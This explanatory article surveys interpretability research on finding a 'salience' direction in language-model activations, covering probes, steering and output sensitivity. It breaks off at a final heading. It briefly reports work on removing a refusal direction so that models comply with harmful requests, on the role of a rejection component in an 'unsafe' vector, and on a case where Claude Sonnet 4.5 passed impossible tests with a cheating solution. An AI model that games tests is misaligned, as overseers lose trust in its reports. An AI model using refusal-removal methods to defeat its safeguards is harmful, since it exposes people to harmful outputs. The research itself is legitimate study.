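# Directions in neural networks that track how much a situation matters

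## What would it mean for a network to represent how much a situation matters?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. To make each prediction, it computes long lists of numbers, and interpretability researchers try to work out what those numbers represent. Some researchers look for a quantity inside the network that rises when more is at stake, when a scene grows more intense, or when a situation has more influence on what the model does next. They usually look for it as a direction, a fixed pattern across the numbers whose strength they can measure and change.

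Such a quantity is usually called salience, a term borrowed from brain science for how strongly a system prioritises something, whether good or bad. Nobody has established a single direction as the salience direction of a language model. Several lines of research use the term or study something similar, including work on risky conversations, emotion concepts, reward and pain. They started from different questions and do not all measure the same thing.

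### Activations, directions and steering

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers, typically several thousand long, and passes the list through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an adjustment from the list and adds it to the list. The running total is called the residual stream, and its state at one layer for one token is called an activation, written h. Layers also pass information from earlier tokens to later ones, so the activation on the last word of a question can reflect the whole question. After the last layer, the model converts the activation into probabilities for the next token.

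*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) used activations from layer 31 of Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model from Meta with 80 layers. A fifty-token question yields fifty activations at that layer alone, so anyone who wants a single reading for the question has to choose one token's activation or combine several.

A direction, v, is a list of numbers as long as h. The projection, h·v, measures how strongly v is present in h. To calculate it, one multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the products. For example, with three numbers instead of thousands, if h = (2, −1, 3) and v = (0, 0.6, 0.8), the projection is 0 − 0.6 + 2.4 = 1.8. If v tracked how dangerous a situation is, texts about more dangerous situations would give larger projections.

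In steering, the researcher uses the same list to change the activations while the model runs. They replace h with h + αv, where α sets the size of the push, and watch how the output changes. In the toy example, α = 2 turns h into (2, 0.2, 4.6) and raises the projection from 1.8 to 3.8. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) states α relative to the average length of the activations at that layer, so a strength of 0.5 means a push half as long as a typical activation. Pushes this large are one reason steering results need controls.

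### The linear representation hypothesis

The linear representation hypothesis is the assumption that a property like danger corresponds to a direction in a network. Its best-known early evidence came from word vectors, where the step from "king" to "queen" roughly matched the step from "man" to "woman". Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, credit a 2022 paper by Elhage and colleagues with making the term popular, and count 612 papers that had used it by December 2025. Researchers have found directions for many properties in language models. Nguyen and Leng (2025), in *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, mention political ideology, sentiment, truthfulness, humour, time and space.

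The strong form of the hypothesis, that every feature a network uses is a direction, is false. Some models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which no single direction can capture. The weak form, that some features are directions, is nearly impossible to refute, because a defender can always say that a counterexample isn't one of the "some". Lee and colleagues therefore want researchers to state the model, layer, feature and data for every such claim.

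One of their examples shows that a probe's accuracy can depend heavily on how researchers define the feature. OthelloGPT is a small network that learned the board game Othello from records of moves. When researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier on the network's activations, to tell black pieces from white ones, its accuracy was only 62–75%. Accuracy reached 99% when they trained it to tell "my piece" from "your piece", because the network had sorted the pieces by that distinction instead. A search for "how much this matters" could likewise fail because the network divides situations up in another way. It could also find something that only correlates with importance in the texts used. This second problem occurs in practice, and *Do You CARE to Generalize?* (Karlekar, Shi and colleagues, 2026) starts from the observation that a direction learned in one context, such as blunt requests,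 often fails in another, such as requests framed as role-play.

A high projection shows that information is available in the activations, but not that later layers use it. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) also argues that a probe and a steering vector are different mathematical objects, even when a computer stores them as identical lists. Suppose we re-describe the activations by doubling every number in the first slot. A steering vector's first entry must then double to keep the push the same, while a probe's first entry must halve to keep the reading the same. So the v in a probe's reading, h·v, and the v in a steered activation, h + αv, need not represent the same thing, and evidence for one does not automatically carry over to the other.

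### Four meanings of "matters"

Suppose a parent writes to a chatbot: "My daughter is four and weighs 16 kilos. How much ibuprofen can I give her?" Someone else asks for another word for "happy". Almost anyone would say the parent's question matters more, but they could be basing that judgement on at least four quantities.

The most obvious measure is the stakes, meaning how large the consequences are for the people or systems in the text. McKenzie and colleagues define a high-stakes interaction as one where a model's actions or outputs could have substantial real-world consequences, and they give medical advice as an example. The dose question scores high on this measure and the synonym question scores low, regardless of how the chatbot replies.

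Intensity, which psychologists call arousal, differs from how much a situation matters. The parent's message is calm, while the person who wants the synonym may be typing in capitals because of a deadline. McKenzie and colleagues included such cases in their training data, and one of their low-stakes examples is a furious outburst about where to have dinner. Good events, such as a child's first steps, can also be as intense as bad ones. There is some evidence that models represent both intensity and sign. In *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs*, Bianco and Shiller (2026) could decode from Gemma-2-9B, a small Google model, whether an option involved pain or pleasure and how intense it was. The sign was perfectly decodable from the first layers, and intensity was most decodable in the middle to late ones. A baseline that used only the words also predicted the sign fairly well, so part of that early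 signal may reflect vocabulary.

A situation can also matter because it affects how well the model is doing at its own goal, meaning whatever the prompt or its training has set it to achieve. *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis* (Han, Chalmers and Izmailov, 2026) uses the term functional welfare for an internal estimate of how well or badly a system is doing by that standard. The model can be doing well when the stakes are high, as when it knows the dosing rules needed to answer the parent's question, and badly when they are low, as when the other user insists on a six-letter synonym beginning with q and rejects every attempt. *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), Anthropic's summary of the work by Sofroniew and colleagues, describes a case of a task going badly. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, activation along a direction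 for "desperate" rose with each failed attempt at a programming task with impossible requirements, then fell once a cheating solution passed the tests. Functional welfare can be positive or negative, so it is a kind of valence. It becomes a measure of importance only if one ignores the sign or asks how much a situation could change it.

Finally, how much a situation matters differs from how much its details affect the model's output. If a chatbot answers every dosing question with the same advice to ring a pharmacist, the child's age, her weight and the name of the drug make no difference to its answer, although the stakes are as high as ever. In the trivial request, changing "happy" to "angry" changes the whole answer.

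"Effect on output" is also ambiguous for a direction, since it can mean that steering along the direction changes the model's behaviour or that the model normally relies on it. In *Same Outcome, Different Readout*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, move through a text maze in which a wind would carry it onto a rewarded or a punished tile. Steering along a direction for good versus bad outcomes changed 3.8% of the model's moves, compared with at most 1% for control directions of equal length. But removing the direction at the layer they had selected only reduced the difference between the model's behaviour after a good forecast and after a bad one from 0.313 to 0.303, so the model hardly relied on the direction there.

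How much a situation matters also depends on whom it matters to. *The Pain Axis* (Tagliabue, Dung and Berg, 2026) reports a direction on which harm aimed at the model scored higher than a user's suffering in all 25 models tested. A message about a child in danger could score fairly low on such a direction. Linguists use "salience" in another sense, to mean the prominence of a person or object within a document. The benchmark *DiscoTrack* (2025) measures this using human-annotated scores between 0 and 5. By that measure, "ibuprofen" is salient in the parent's message whether or not the dose is safe.

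These meanings are easier to separate in theory than in an experiment. Sofroniew and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the sentence "I just took {X} mg of tylenol for my back pain" and varied only the number. Just before the reply, the projection on "afraid" rose as the dose became life-threatening, and the projection on "calm" fell. Since the wording stayed nearly constant, the activations must reflect what the number means. But a larger overdose simultaneously raises the stakes, makes the scene more intense, makes the news worse and calls for a different answer. The experiment cannot show which of these the directions follow, and Sofroniew and colleagues do not present it as a test of that.

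### Why importance looks like good or bad

Salience is most easily confused with valence, which is how good or bad something is. Brain researchers encountered this problem first. In *Dissociating Valuation and Saliency Signals during Decision-Making*, Litt, Plassmann and colleagues (2011) showed twenty hungry volunteers pictures of sixty foods, from crisps to canned liverwurst, and asked whether they would eat each one after the scan. Answers ranged from −2 (a strong no) to +2 (a strong yes). A valence signal should rise steadily across that range, while a salience signal should depend on the size of the number but not its sign, which gives a U shape.

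| Outcome | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valence signal | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Salience signal | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Mixture: salience minus half of valence | 3 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

The rows for valence and salience are identical in the right half of the table. *Disentangling neural representations of value and salience in the human brain* (2014) notes that the two correlate perfectly in experiments that use only rewards. With only bad outcomes, one rises as the other falls, but they are just as hard to tell apart because the sign of a direction is arbitrary. Distinguishing them takes a test that includes good, neutral and bad outcomes. In *Impact of appetitive and aversive outcomes on brain responses*, Bissonette, Gentry and colleagues (2014) set out the rule that valence places neutral outcomes between good and bad ones, while salience places both extremes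 above neutral.

Many of the obvious contrasts for testing language models cover only one arm of the U-shaped relation between how good or bad a situation is and how much it matters. A probe trained to separate texts about serious harm from harmless ones may equally have learned importance or badness, and more data of the same kind will not distinguish the two. Testing the probe on good news of great consequence, such as a cure, an acquittal or a rescue, would.

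The test is harder to interpret when a signal carries both quantities, as Bissonette and colleagues note some brain signals do. Such a signal forms a U with one arm higher than the other, as in the bottom row of the table. Ordinary language has the same asymmetry. *Decoding the essence of two-character Chinese words* found that, in ratings of about 20,000 words, people judged extremely negative words more arousing than extremely positive ones. A network trained on human text may well learn this asymmetry, so a lopsided U in its activations could mean either that the signal mixes salience with the other quantity or that it accurately reflects how people write.

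When a situation is both good and bad, its salience could be the size of its net value or the sum of the sizes of its good and bad parts. Suppose a job offer is worth +2, but taking it means leaving a sick parent, which is worth −2. The first definition gives a salience of 0, and the second gives 4. Bissonette and colleagues describe a human study that found a signal matching the second definition in one brain region. Researchers studying language models need to specify which definition they mean before they can say how a salience direction should respond to a dilemma.

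Even a clean U-shaped response leaves some ambiguity about what it tracks. In *Neural signals implicated in the processing of appetitive and aversive events*, Vázquez, Schneider and Roesch (2022) use "salience" for whatever drives attention, arousal and motivation together, and say they do not try to separate the three.

### Why people look for such directions

One reason to use probes is to save money. The model has already computed its activations in order to answer, so reading a projection from them takes almost no extra computation. McKenzie and colleagues found that their probes performed about as well as separate medium-sized language models monitoring the conversation, with roughly a millionth of the computation. They propose using probes as a first filter that passes doubtful cases to a more expensive monitor.

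Other researchers want to explain a model's choices. Sofroniew and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 choose between pairs drawn from 64 activities, then ranked the activities with Elo scores, the rating system used for chess players. An activity's score had a correlation of 0.71 with its projection on the "blissful" direction. Steering with that direction raised scores by 212 points on average, while steering with "hostile" lowered them by 303. These valence effects help explain which task a model picks, but they leave open why it might check a dose twice and yet supply a synonym quickly. A salience direction, if one exists, might explain that difference.

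A third motive comes from the debate over AI welfare. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) argues that welfare-like states already shape what models do and will explain more of their behaviour as their goals become more coherent. Anthropic says that its emotion findings do not show whether a model feels anything. Mistaking importance for valence would be especially harmful in this debate. If a direction that people read as pain in fact tracked urgency, they would think a model was suffering when it was working on a pressing but harmless task, and they would overlook a model in a state that was bad but not urgent.

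## How is such a direction found and tested?

Much of the work on these directions follows the method of *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024), which studied why chat models refuse harmful requests. The researchers ran 13 open-weight chat models on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. At every layer, and at each of the formatting tokens between the instruction and the reply, they averaged the activations for each group and subtracted one average from the other. This gave them many candidate vectors per model. They then used separate instructions to choose the vector that stopped the model refusing when they removed it, made the model refuse when they added it, and otherwise changed as little as possible.

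The models complied with many requests they had previously refused when the chosen vectors were removed, and adding the vector made Gemma 7B refuse to list the health benefits of yoga, on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

Refusal suits this method because it is easy to recognise: Arditi and colleagues could detect most cases by searching for phrases like "I'm sorry". Importance has no such clear sign. A model that treated everything as important might write longer answers, add warnings, check its work or refuse, any of which could have another cause. A search for an importance direction must therefore rely more on how well the direction separates texts by importance, which is weaker evidence.

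### The recipes

Difference-in-means is the simplest recipe. The researcher collects texts that have the property and texts that lack it, averages the activations of each group, and subtracts:

v = μ₁ − μ₀

Here μ₁ is the average for the texts with the property and μ₀ is the average for the rest. Subtracting one from the other removes what the groups share and leaves every difference between them, including unintended ones.

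Researchers compare two such vectors, a and b, by their cosine, which is a·b divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) computed difference-in-means vectors for 36 behaviours of Llama 2-7B-Chat. For most behaviours, 150 pairs of examples were enough to give a vector whose cosine with the 500-pair vector was above 0.95.

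A logistic probe looks for the best boundary between the groups instead of the line between their averages. It turns a projection into a probability:

p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

Training adjusts the weights w and the offset b until p is close to 1 for texts with the property and close to 0 for the others. The direction is w, with one complication. Some entries of an activation vary far more than others, so Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, first standardise each entry by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, s. The probe then learns weights for standardised entries. To read raw activations with it, one has to divide each weight by the matching s:

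vⱼ = wⱼ / sⱼ

Suppose the first entry has a standard deviation of 10, the second has one of 0.5, and the probe gives both standardised entries a weight of 1. The reading direction for raw activations is then (0.1, 2). But adding (1, 1) to the standardised entries adds (10, 0.5) to the raw ones, and the cosine between this vector and the reading direction is only 0.10. Yao and colleagues described this difference between probes and steering vectors, and a routine preprocessing step can produce it.

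Both recipes treat the property as either present or absent. If people have rated the texts on a scale, a regression can use the grades. It chooses w and b to minimise

Σ (yᵢ − w·hᵢ − b)² + λ|w|²

where yᵢ is the rating of text i, and the λ term penalises large weights so that the fit does not follow accidents of the sample. This suits salience, because one can ask people how much a situation matters and, separately, how good it is, and then fit a direction to each set of ratings.

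Intensity, or arousal, seems harder to recover than valence, at least from single words. *Psychological Constructs in Shared Semantic Space* (2026) reports regressions on ratings of 13,915 English words, using ready-made word vectors and no language model. The correlation was 0.73 for valence and 0.58 for arousal. *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (2026) compares axes from inside a language model with ratings of 44,728 words, and the correlations peaked at 0.71 for valence and 0.23 for arousal. The paper suggests that the arousal correlation is lower because arousal depends on context, which an isolated word lacks.

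Any of these vectors can pick up large but irrelevant variation, such as differences in style. One remedy uses control texts. Principal component analysis finds the directions u₁, u₂ and so on along which the controls differ most from each other, and the researcher subtracts the part of v that lies along each:

v′ = v − Σ (uᵢ·v) uᵢ

In *The Pain Axis*, Tagliabue, Dung and Berg removed enough principal components to account for half the variance among their control sentences. In *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, Berg and Kaiser (2026) removed the first ten principal components of 96 neutral passages. This step can also remove the signal researchers want to find. If the control texts range from dull to thrilling, intensity may be one of their main components, and a cleaned "salience" vector would lose it.

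The last recipe, the sparse autoencoder, needs no labelled texts for training. It is a second network that learns to rebuild activations from a long list of features, of which only a few are active at once:

f = φ(W_enc h + b_enc), ĥ = W_dec f + b_dec

The function φ sets weak features to zero, and ĥ is the rebuilt activation. Each feature has one vector in W_enc for reading it from the activation and another in W_dec for writing it back. Researchers label the features afterwards, usually with a language model's help, and the labels are often wrong. Tagliabue and colleagues found that features labelled "pain and suffering" in three models often encoded something else.

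*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared the methods on 500 concepts in two Gemma models. It measured detection by AUROC, the chance that a random text with the concept scores higher than a random text without it. Autoencoder features chosen by their labels averaged 0.695, compared with 0.942 for difference-in-means and 0.940 for a probe. Choosing features by their accuracy on labelled examples raised the average to 0.917, so bad feature labels probably explain much of the gap.

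Every method also requires choosing which tokens and which layer to use. Karlekar, Shi and colleagues took the last token of the prompt. Berg and Kaiser averaged over all the tokens in a passage and used the middle layer. Tagliabue and colleagues tried both the last token and the average, ended each sentence with "I feel:", and picked the layer where held-out sentences separated best.

The result can depend on which token the direction is read from. Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026), in *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, extracted directions for 512 concepts from Llama-3.1-8B, using one of four adjacent formatting tokens that follow every prompt. With the first token, steering worked for about 75% of fears, such as a fear of marriage, compared with 9–12% for the other three. For moods, it worked for 73% with the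 first token and 99% with the third. A search for a salience direction might therefore fail only because the researcher read from the wrong token.

### How the baseline decides what the direction means

Suppose each activation in a network had only two numbers, valence and arousal. Suppose the average activation was (0, 0) for neutral text, (−4, 3) for pain, (−3, 5) for fear and (4, 3) for joy. These invented numbers show how much the direction one finds depends on which average one subtracts.

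| Contrast | Resulting vector | Cosine with valence | Cosine with arousal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pain minus neutral | (−4, 3) | −0.80 | 0.60 |
| Pain minus joy | (−8, 0) | −1.00 | 0.00 |
| Pain minus fear | (−1, −2) | −0.45 | −0.89 |
| Pain minus the average of fear, joy and neutral | (−4.3, 0.3) | −1.00 | 0.08 |
| Average of pain and joy, minus neutral | (0, 3) | 0.00 | 1.00 |

A researcher could reasonably call any of the first four vectors "the pain direction". The first is a mixture. If we scale it to length 1, neutral text projects to 0 and pain to 5, so it passes the most obvious test. But fear projects to 5.4, higher than pain, and joy, which is exactly as intense as pain, projects to −1.4, below neutral text.

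Subtracting joy from pain leaves only valence, because the two are equally intense. Subtracting fear instead leaves a vector that mostly tracks calmness. Pain scores above fear on this vector, as intended, but neutral text scores above both. Pooling the three controls nearly removes arousal here, because two of them are intense.

Only the last contrast isolates arousal, because the valences of the good and bad texts cancel out. A team that used only triumphs would get (4, 3), and a team that used only disasters would get (−4, 3). Both vectors have the same arousal component, but their cosine is −0.28, so the teams might think they had found roughly opposite things.

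*Nine Emotion Centroids* (2026) warns against confusing valence with arousal in this way and avoids a two-way contrast. It averages about 50 paragraphs for each of nine emotions and takes the direction along which the nine averages differ most. That direction turned out to be valence, so choosing it from the data does not lead to salience either. Even the last row of the table would not be enough to support a claim about stakes. The calm question about a child's ibuprofen dose has high stakes but low arousal, so separating stakes from arousal requires a third axis and texts in which one is high and the other is low.

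### What a claim of salience has to pass

Seven tests matter most, and each removes a different rival explanation.

1. Intense good texts should score as high as intense bad ones, with neutral texts below both. This rules out valence. Tagliabue and colleagues had 200 sentences about intense positive experiences, and in all 25 models their direction separated pain from them. That result supports a claim about pain, but it would count against a claim about salience.

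2. The topic and wording should stay fixed while the importance changes. Otherwise the direction may track vocabulary. In one training pair that Bajwa and Poesio show, the high-stakes message is about a failing dam and contains the words "Lives are at stake", while the low-stakes one is about designing a park. A probe could tell those apart by subject or by the word "stake". Tagliabue and colleagues made a version of their sentences with a rigid template, changing only one or two key words. The held-out AUROC was 0.85–0.94 across models, against 0.91–1.00 for freely worded sentences.

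3. The direction should beat a baseline made from static word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector whatever its context. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, averaged such vectors over the pain sentences, ignoring word order, and still separated pain from the controls with an AUROC of 0.85–0.88. The same method identified emotions at 0.84–0.88 in stories written to avoid naming them. So a score of 0.85 on text about serious events would be poor evidence that a network represents importance. Word order gives a stricter test. "The dose was lethal, not safe" and "The dose was safe, not lethal" have the same average word vector.

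4. The direction should work on data of another kind, not only on held-out examples from the same source. This rules out quirks of the dataset. Bajwa and Poesio trained their stakes probes on single messages written by a language model and tested them on real conversations with several turns. The author of the texts matters too. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) reports that stories by a Gemma model gave cleaner valence directions than stories by Apertus 8B, even inside Apertus.

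5. A random direction of the same length should have a much smaller effect when added. Any large push disturbs a network, and this control measures the disturbance. Berg and Kaiser fix the length by adding dρR·v/|v|, where R is the typical length of an activation, ρ is the largest fraction of R that leaves the text coherent, and d is the dose. With v scaled in this way, random and real directions give pushes of equal size at each dose.

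6. The effect should grow with the dose. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) derives the expected shape under a linear representation. The log-odds of the behaviour change in proportion to the dose, so its probability follows an S-curve. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) reports a case roughly like this. When researchers steered with a pain direction, the number of completions with words such as "guilty" or "worthless" went from 0 to 3, 9 and 10 out of 10 as the strength rose. A random direction gave 0 or 1. But none of the 160 completions in the experiment contained a word for physical pain, so a specific, dose-dependent effect need not match the label on the vector.

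7. Removing the direction should change behaviour that depends on importance. This rules out information that the network carries but does not use. Arditi and colleagues replaced every activation x with x − (r·x)r, where r is the direction scaled to length 1, at all layers and tokens. Removal at one layer is a weaker test, because later layers may write the same information again.

*RAPTOR* (2026) gives a formula for how much steering along a probe's direction raises the probe's own score. If w is the probe's weight vector and v is w scaled to length 1, adding αv to an activation raises the score at that layer by exactly α|w|, whatever the activation was. This would be true even of a meaningless probe, so the rise can't be used to test the direction.

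### Why steering works for some behaviours and not others

Steering that works on average can still fail in many cases. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) tried seven ways of writing the training prompts in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*. All seven moved behaviour in the intended direction on average, but steering often had the opposite effect on individual examples.

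Braun's thesis examines why steering works well for some behaviours and badly for others by looking at the geometry of the training examples. Each pair of examples gives a difference vector, and the steering vector is the average of these differences. For behaviours that steered well, the individual differences had high cosine similarity with the average. For those that steered badly, the differences were scattered, and some were at right angles to the average. Steering also worked better when the two groups of examples formed separate clusters along the vector instead of overlapping. Braun concludes that a single direction is often too simple an approximation of how the network represents a behaviour.

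If Braun's pattern carries over, a salience vector should steer less reliably than a valence vector, even when the network represents both equally well. In the invented example, the triumphs give a difference of (4, 3) and the disasters give (−4, 3), so the average is (0, 3). Each difference has a cosine of only 0.6 with that average. A vector for valence alone, built from joy minus pain, would not have this disagreement.

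A vector can also contain parts that work against each other. In *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026) built an "unsafe" direction by taking the average activation for very unsafe exchanges and subtracting the average for safe ones. They then matched each unsafe activation with a similar safe one and trained a small sparse autoencoder on the differences. Some of the components it found were about cyberattacks or explosives, while others pushed the model to call a request illegal.

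This explained why the full vector left compliance with harmful requests at or below its normal level in three of four settings. When Hiramatsu and colleagues removed a rejection component from the vector for layer 13 of Qwen2.5-7B, the compliance score rose from 0.057 to 0.352, though the gains elsewhere were small or absent. A vector for high stakes could easily be a similar mix of medicine, money, danger and caution, and steering with it might show only the effects of caution.

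Karlekar, Shi and colleagues try to make directions hold up across contexts. Their method, CARE, fits one shared direction, w₀, together with a correction for each context z at right angles to it:

p = σ(w₀·h + w_z·h + b)

Karlekar and colleagues trained CARE on data where the context strongly predicted the answer, then weakened or reversed that link in the test data. CARE measured grammatical number, harmful requests and toxicity more accurately than standard probes did, and the shared direction also worked in contexts that were not in the training data. They did not study salience, but the method suits it. If good news and bad news were treated as two contexts, the shared part of (4, 3) and (−4, 3) would be (0, 3), and the corrections would hold the valence.

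### Why a direction that reads well may steer badly

Wu and colleagues found that difference-in-means and the logistic probe detected concepts equally well. They scored steering from 0 to 2, and difference-in-means averaged 0.239 while the probe averaged 0.098. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored 0.894.

As another invented example, suppose the first entry of an activation holds importance plus text length, and the second holds text length alone. Subtracting the second entry from the first gives importance, so a good probe learns (1, −1). But the network represents importance as (1, 0). The probe's −1 is there only to cancel text length, so steering with the probe's vector would raise importance but also lower the text length passed to later layers.

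How closely the methods agree depends on the data. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports cosines of 0.98–0.99 between logistic and difference-in-means directions for compassion in two models. For honesty in Qwen, where the two groups overlapped more, the cosine fell to 0.80. For a "pro-human values" direction in OLMo-3-32B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, the two methods gave directions with a cosine of only about 0.40 to 0.44 on the same data. In a space with this many dimensions, unrelated directions have cosines very close to 0, so these two are related, but they are about 65 degrees apart, which is too far to treat either as the only direction for the property.

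No single method for finding a direction always steers best. On Llama-3.1-8B, Bajwa and Poesio found that logistic probes were best at detecting deception and high stakes, while difference-in-means directions were best for steering. The pattern reversed for sycophancy, meaning agreement with a user's false belief, which they attribute partly to the data.

The effect of steering also depends on the layer. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, found that a probe on Gemma-2-2B was more than 93% accurate at every layer, but steering at the early layers did nothing. Billa could predict success by applying the model's own final step early, to the activations of a middle or late layer, and checking whether it already gave the right next word. Across 24 concept families and five models, this measure had a rank correlation of 0.86–0.91 with the effect of steering. Steering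 towards Paris at layer 22 of 26 made the model place Big Ben in "the heart of Paris, France", but doing so at layer 13 had no effect.

The OLMo direction separated held-out examples perfectly at all five layers tested, from 16 to 48 out of 64, but steering with it worked cleanly at layer 24 and had little effect at layers 40 and 48. The difference from Billa's result may come from the tasks. Billa was changing a single next word, which the late layers are about to produce, while a change in values has to affect a whole passage. Salience seems closer to a change in values, and Billa's measure would be hard to apply to it because no single word expresses salience.

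## Can a network's own sensitivity show what matters to its output?

The methods described so far need someone to decide which texts are important. An alternative that needs no human ratings is to change an activation slightly and measure how much the model's output changes. But this measures only the activation's effect on the output, which can be small even when the stakes are high.

### How to measure output sensitivity

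Let p be the model's probabilities for the next token. A researcher nudges an activation h by a small amount ε along a direction v of length 1, which gives new probabilities q. The KL divergence measures how far the two sets of probabilities differ:

KL(p‖q) = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ)

The output sensitivity along a direction v is the KL divergence, in nats, between the network's output distributions with and without a nudge along v. It is 0 when the two distributions are identical.

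For very small nudges there is a useful approximation. Just before the model computes its probabilities, it has a score for each token, called a logit. The Jacobian, J, is a table of how fast each logit changes with each entry of the activation, so Jv lists the logit changes per unit of push along v. Then:

KL ≈ ½ε² vᵀFv, where F = Jᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)J

The divergence has no first-order term in ε because it is at its minimum when ε is 0. vᵀFv is the variance of the logit changes, with each token weighted by its probability. A nudge therefore affects the output when it raises the logits of some likely tokens relative to others.

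Suppose a model is about to answer "yes" or "no", and its activation has only two entries. Each unit of the first entry adds 1 to the logit of "yes" and nothing to that of "no". Each unit of the second adds 3 to both. With ε = 0.2:

| Nudge along | Probability of "yes" | Variance of logit changes | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First entry | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.0050 |
| First entry | 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.0002 |
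| Second entry | Any | 0 | 0 |

The second entry changes the logits most but has no effect on the output probabilities, because they depend only on the differences between logits. The first entry has about 25 times more effect when the answer is evenly balanced than when it is nearly settled. *Beyond Confidence* (2026), which uses the Jacobian of the probabilities instead of the logits, makes the same general point that sensitivity depends on the current output distribution as well as on the network's weights.

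### Why a sensitive direction does not measure sensitivity

In the example, the output is sensitive to the first entry, but the entry's value doesn't measure that sensitivity. Suppose the entry equals the "yes" logit minus the "no" logit. It is then 0 when both answers are equally likely, about 4.6 when "yes" has a probability of 99%, and about −4.6 when "no" does. Sensitivity is highest at 0 and equally low at −4.6 and 4.6. A projection that rises steadily across that range can't track sensitivity, for the same reason that a valence direction can't track salience.

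We can call a direction v a lever at h if pushing along it changes the output a lot, meaning that vᵀF(h)v is large. A direction r is a gauge if, across many situations, the projection r·h rises with the output's sensitivity, measured as the average of vᵀF(h)v over many directions v. Steering experiments look for levers, while a salience signal in the literal sense would be a gauge.

To look for a direction that tracks this sensitivity, a researcher could take several thousand prompts on many subjects, push each activation in a few hundred directions, and average the resulting KL divergences for each activation. They would then fit a regression that predicts these averages from the original activations, and test it on subjects left out of the fit. The regression would have to predict better than the output's entropy, which measures how spread out the next-token probabilities are, because the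 formula already ties sensitivity to that spread. Finally, they would add the fitted direction to new activations and check whether the output became more responsive to other pushes.

No published work appears to have done this whole experiment.

### The closest experiments

Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026) come closest in *Confidence Without Cause*, though they changed details in the text instead of nudging activations. They wrote 155 families of physics problems. The four problems in a family differ in one detail, which a computer algebra system proved cannot affect the answer. In one family, the task is to find the kinetic energy of a moving object, and the irrelevant detail is the floor area of the laboratory. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open-weight model, gave the right answer for all four floor areas, but the probability it assigned to that answer fell by almost two thirds from the smallest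 floor area to the largest.

Mishra and colleagues called a family sensitive if the log-probability of the correct answer dropped by at least 0.5 nats. Half of the 140 families they labelled for Qwen were sensitive, compared with 23% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They trained a probe to predict sensitivity from Qwen's activations before it answered. The probe's AUROC was 0.760, compared with 0.651 for a classifier that used only the words of the prompt and 0.727 for one that used the entropy of the output. With so few families, the difference between the probe and the entropy classifier could easily be chance.

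Two results also suggest that the probe did not find a single direction that tracks sensitivity. The probe direction for irrelevant variables, such as floor area, had a cosine of only 0.018 with the one for distractors in the same units as the answer. Adding the probe direction to stable families raised their sensitivity, but only 37% crossed the threshold even at high strength. This kind of sensitivity is also a fault, since an ideal solver would show no drop at all. Activation along a direction that tracked it would rise when a model is distracted, which is very different from rising when something important is at stake.

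In *Are language models aware of the road not taken?*, Zur, Geiger and colleagues (2025) studied sensitivity during reasoning by having Llama-3.2 3B work out whether a book was sold at a profit or a loss. They repeatedly restarted its reasoning from each token to see which answers it could still reach, and tried to steer it towards the correct answer, a 3% profit. Steering worked fairly well until the model wrote the word "loss", then almost stopped working. Across the tokens of this problem, steering success correlated at 0.57 with the probability that the model would reach that answer without steering (both on log scales). This fits the yes-or-no example, in which nudges have little effect once the answer is nearly settled.

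In ten problems, Zur and colleagues also predicted the probabilities of the final answers with a linear probe on Llama's activations. The probe did better than one trained on another model's activations for the same text, so it was using information beyond the wording. One could estimate sensitivity from the predicted probabilities. But sensitivity is a curved function of those probabilities, as in the example, so the estimate need not lie along any direction in the activations.

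Other methods measure sensitivity by disturbing the network. *Calibrating LLM Confidence by Probing Perturbed Representation Stability* (2025) records, among other things, how large a push it takes to change the model's top choice of token. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) compares activations from the first few tokens with and without steering and uses a set of decision trees to predict whether steering will succeed. The predictions have an F1 score (a measure of accuracy averaged over outcomes) of about 0.7 on new concepts. Neither method measures sensitivity from a single direction in an undisturbed activation.

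Some neurons control a model's confidence. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) describes neurons that mostly add to parts of the activation with almost no direct effect on the logits. They affect the output through LayerNorm, which rescales the whole activation to a standard size. If a neuron adds length in one of these parts, the rescaling shrinks everything else and the probabilities become more even. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) reports that removing three such neurons from GPT-2 Medium lowered the entropy of its predictions by over 3% but changed its overall prediction error by only 0.1%. These neurons affect confidence, but their activity would measure the output's sensitivity to other changes only if it rose and fell with that sensitivity.

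### What happens when researchers push activations

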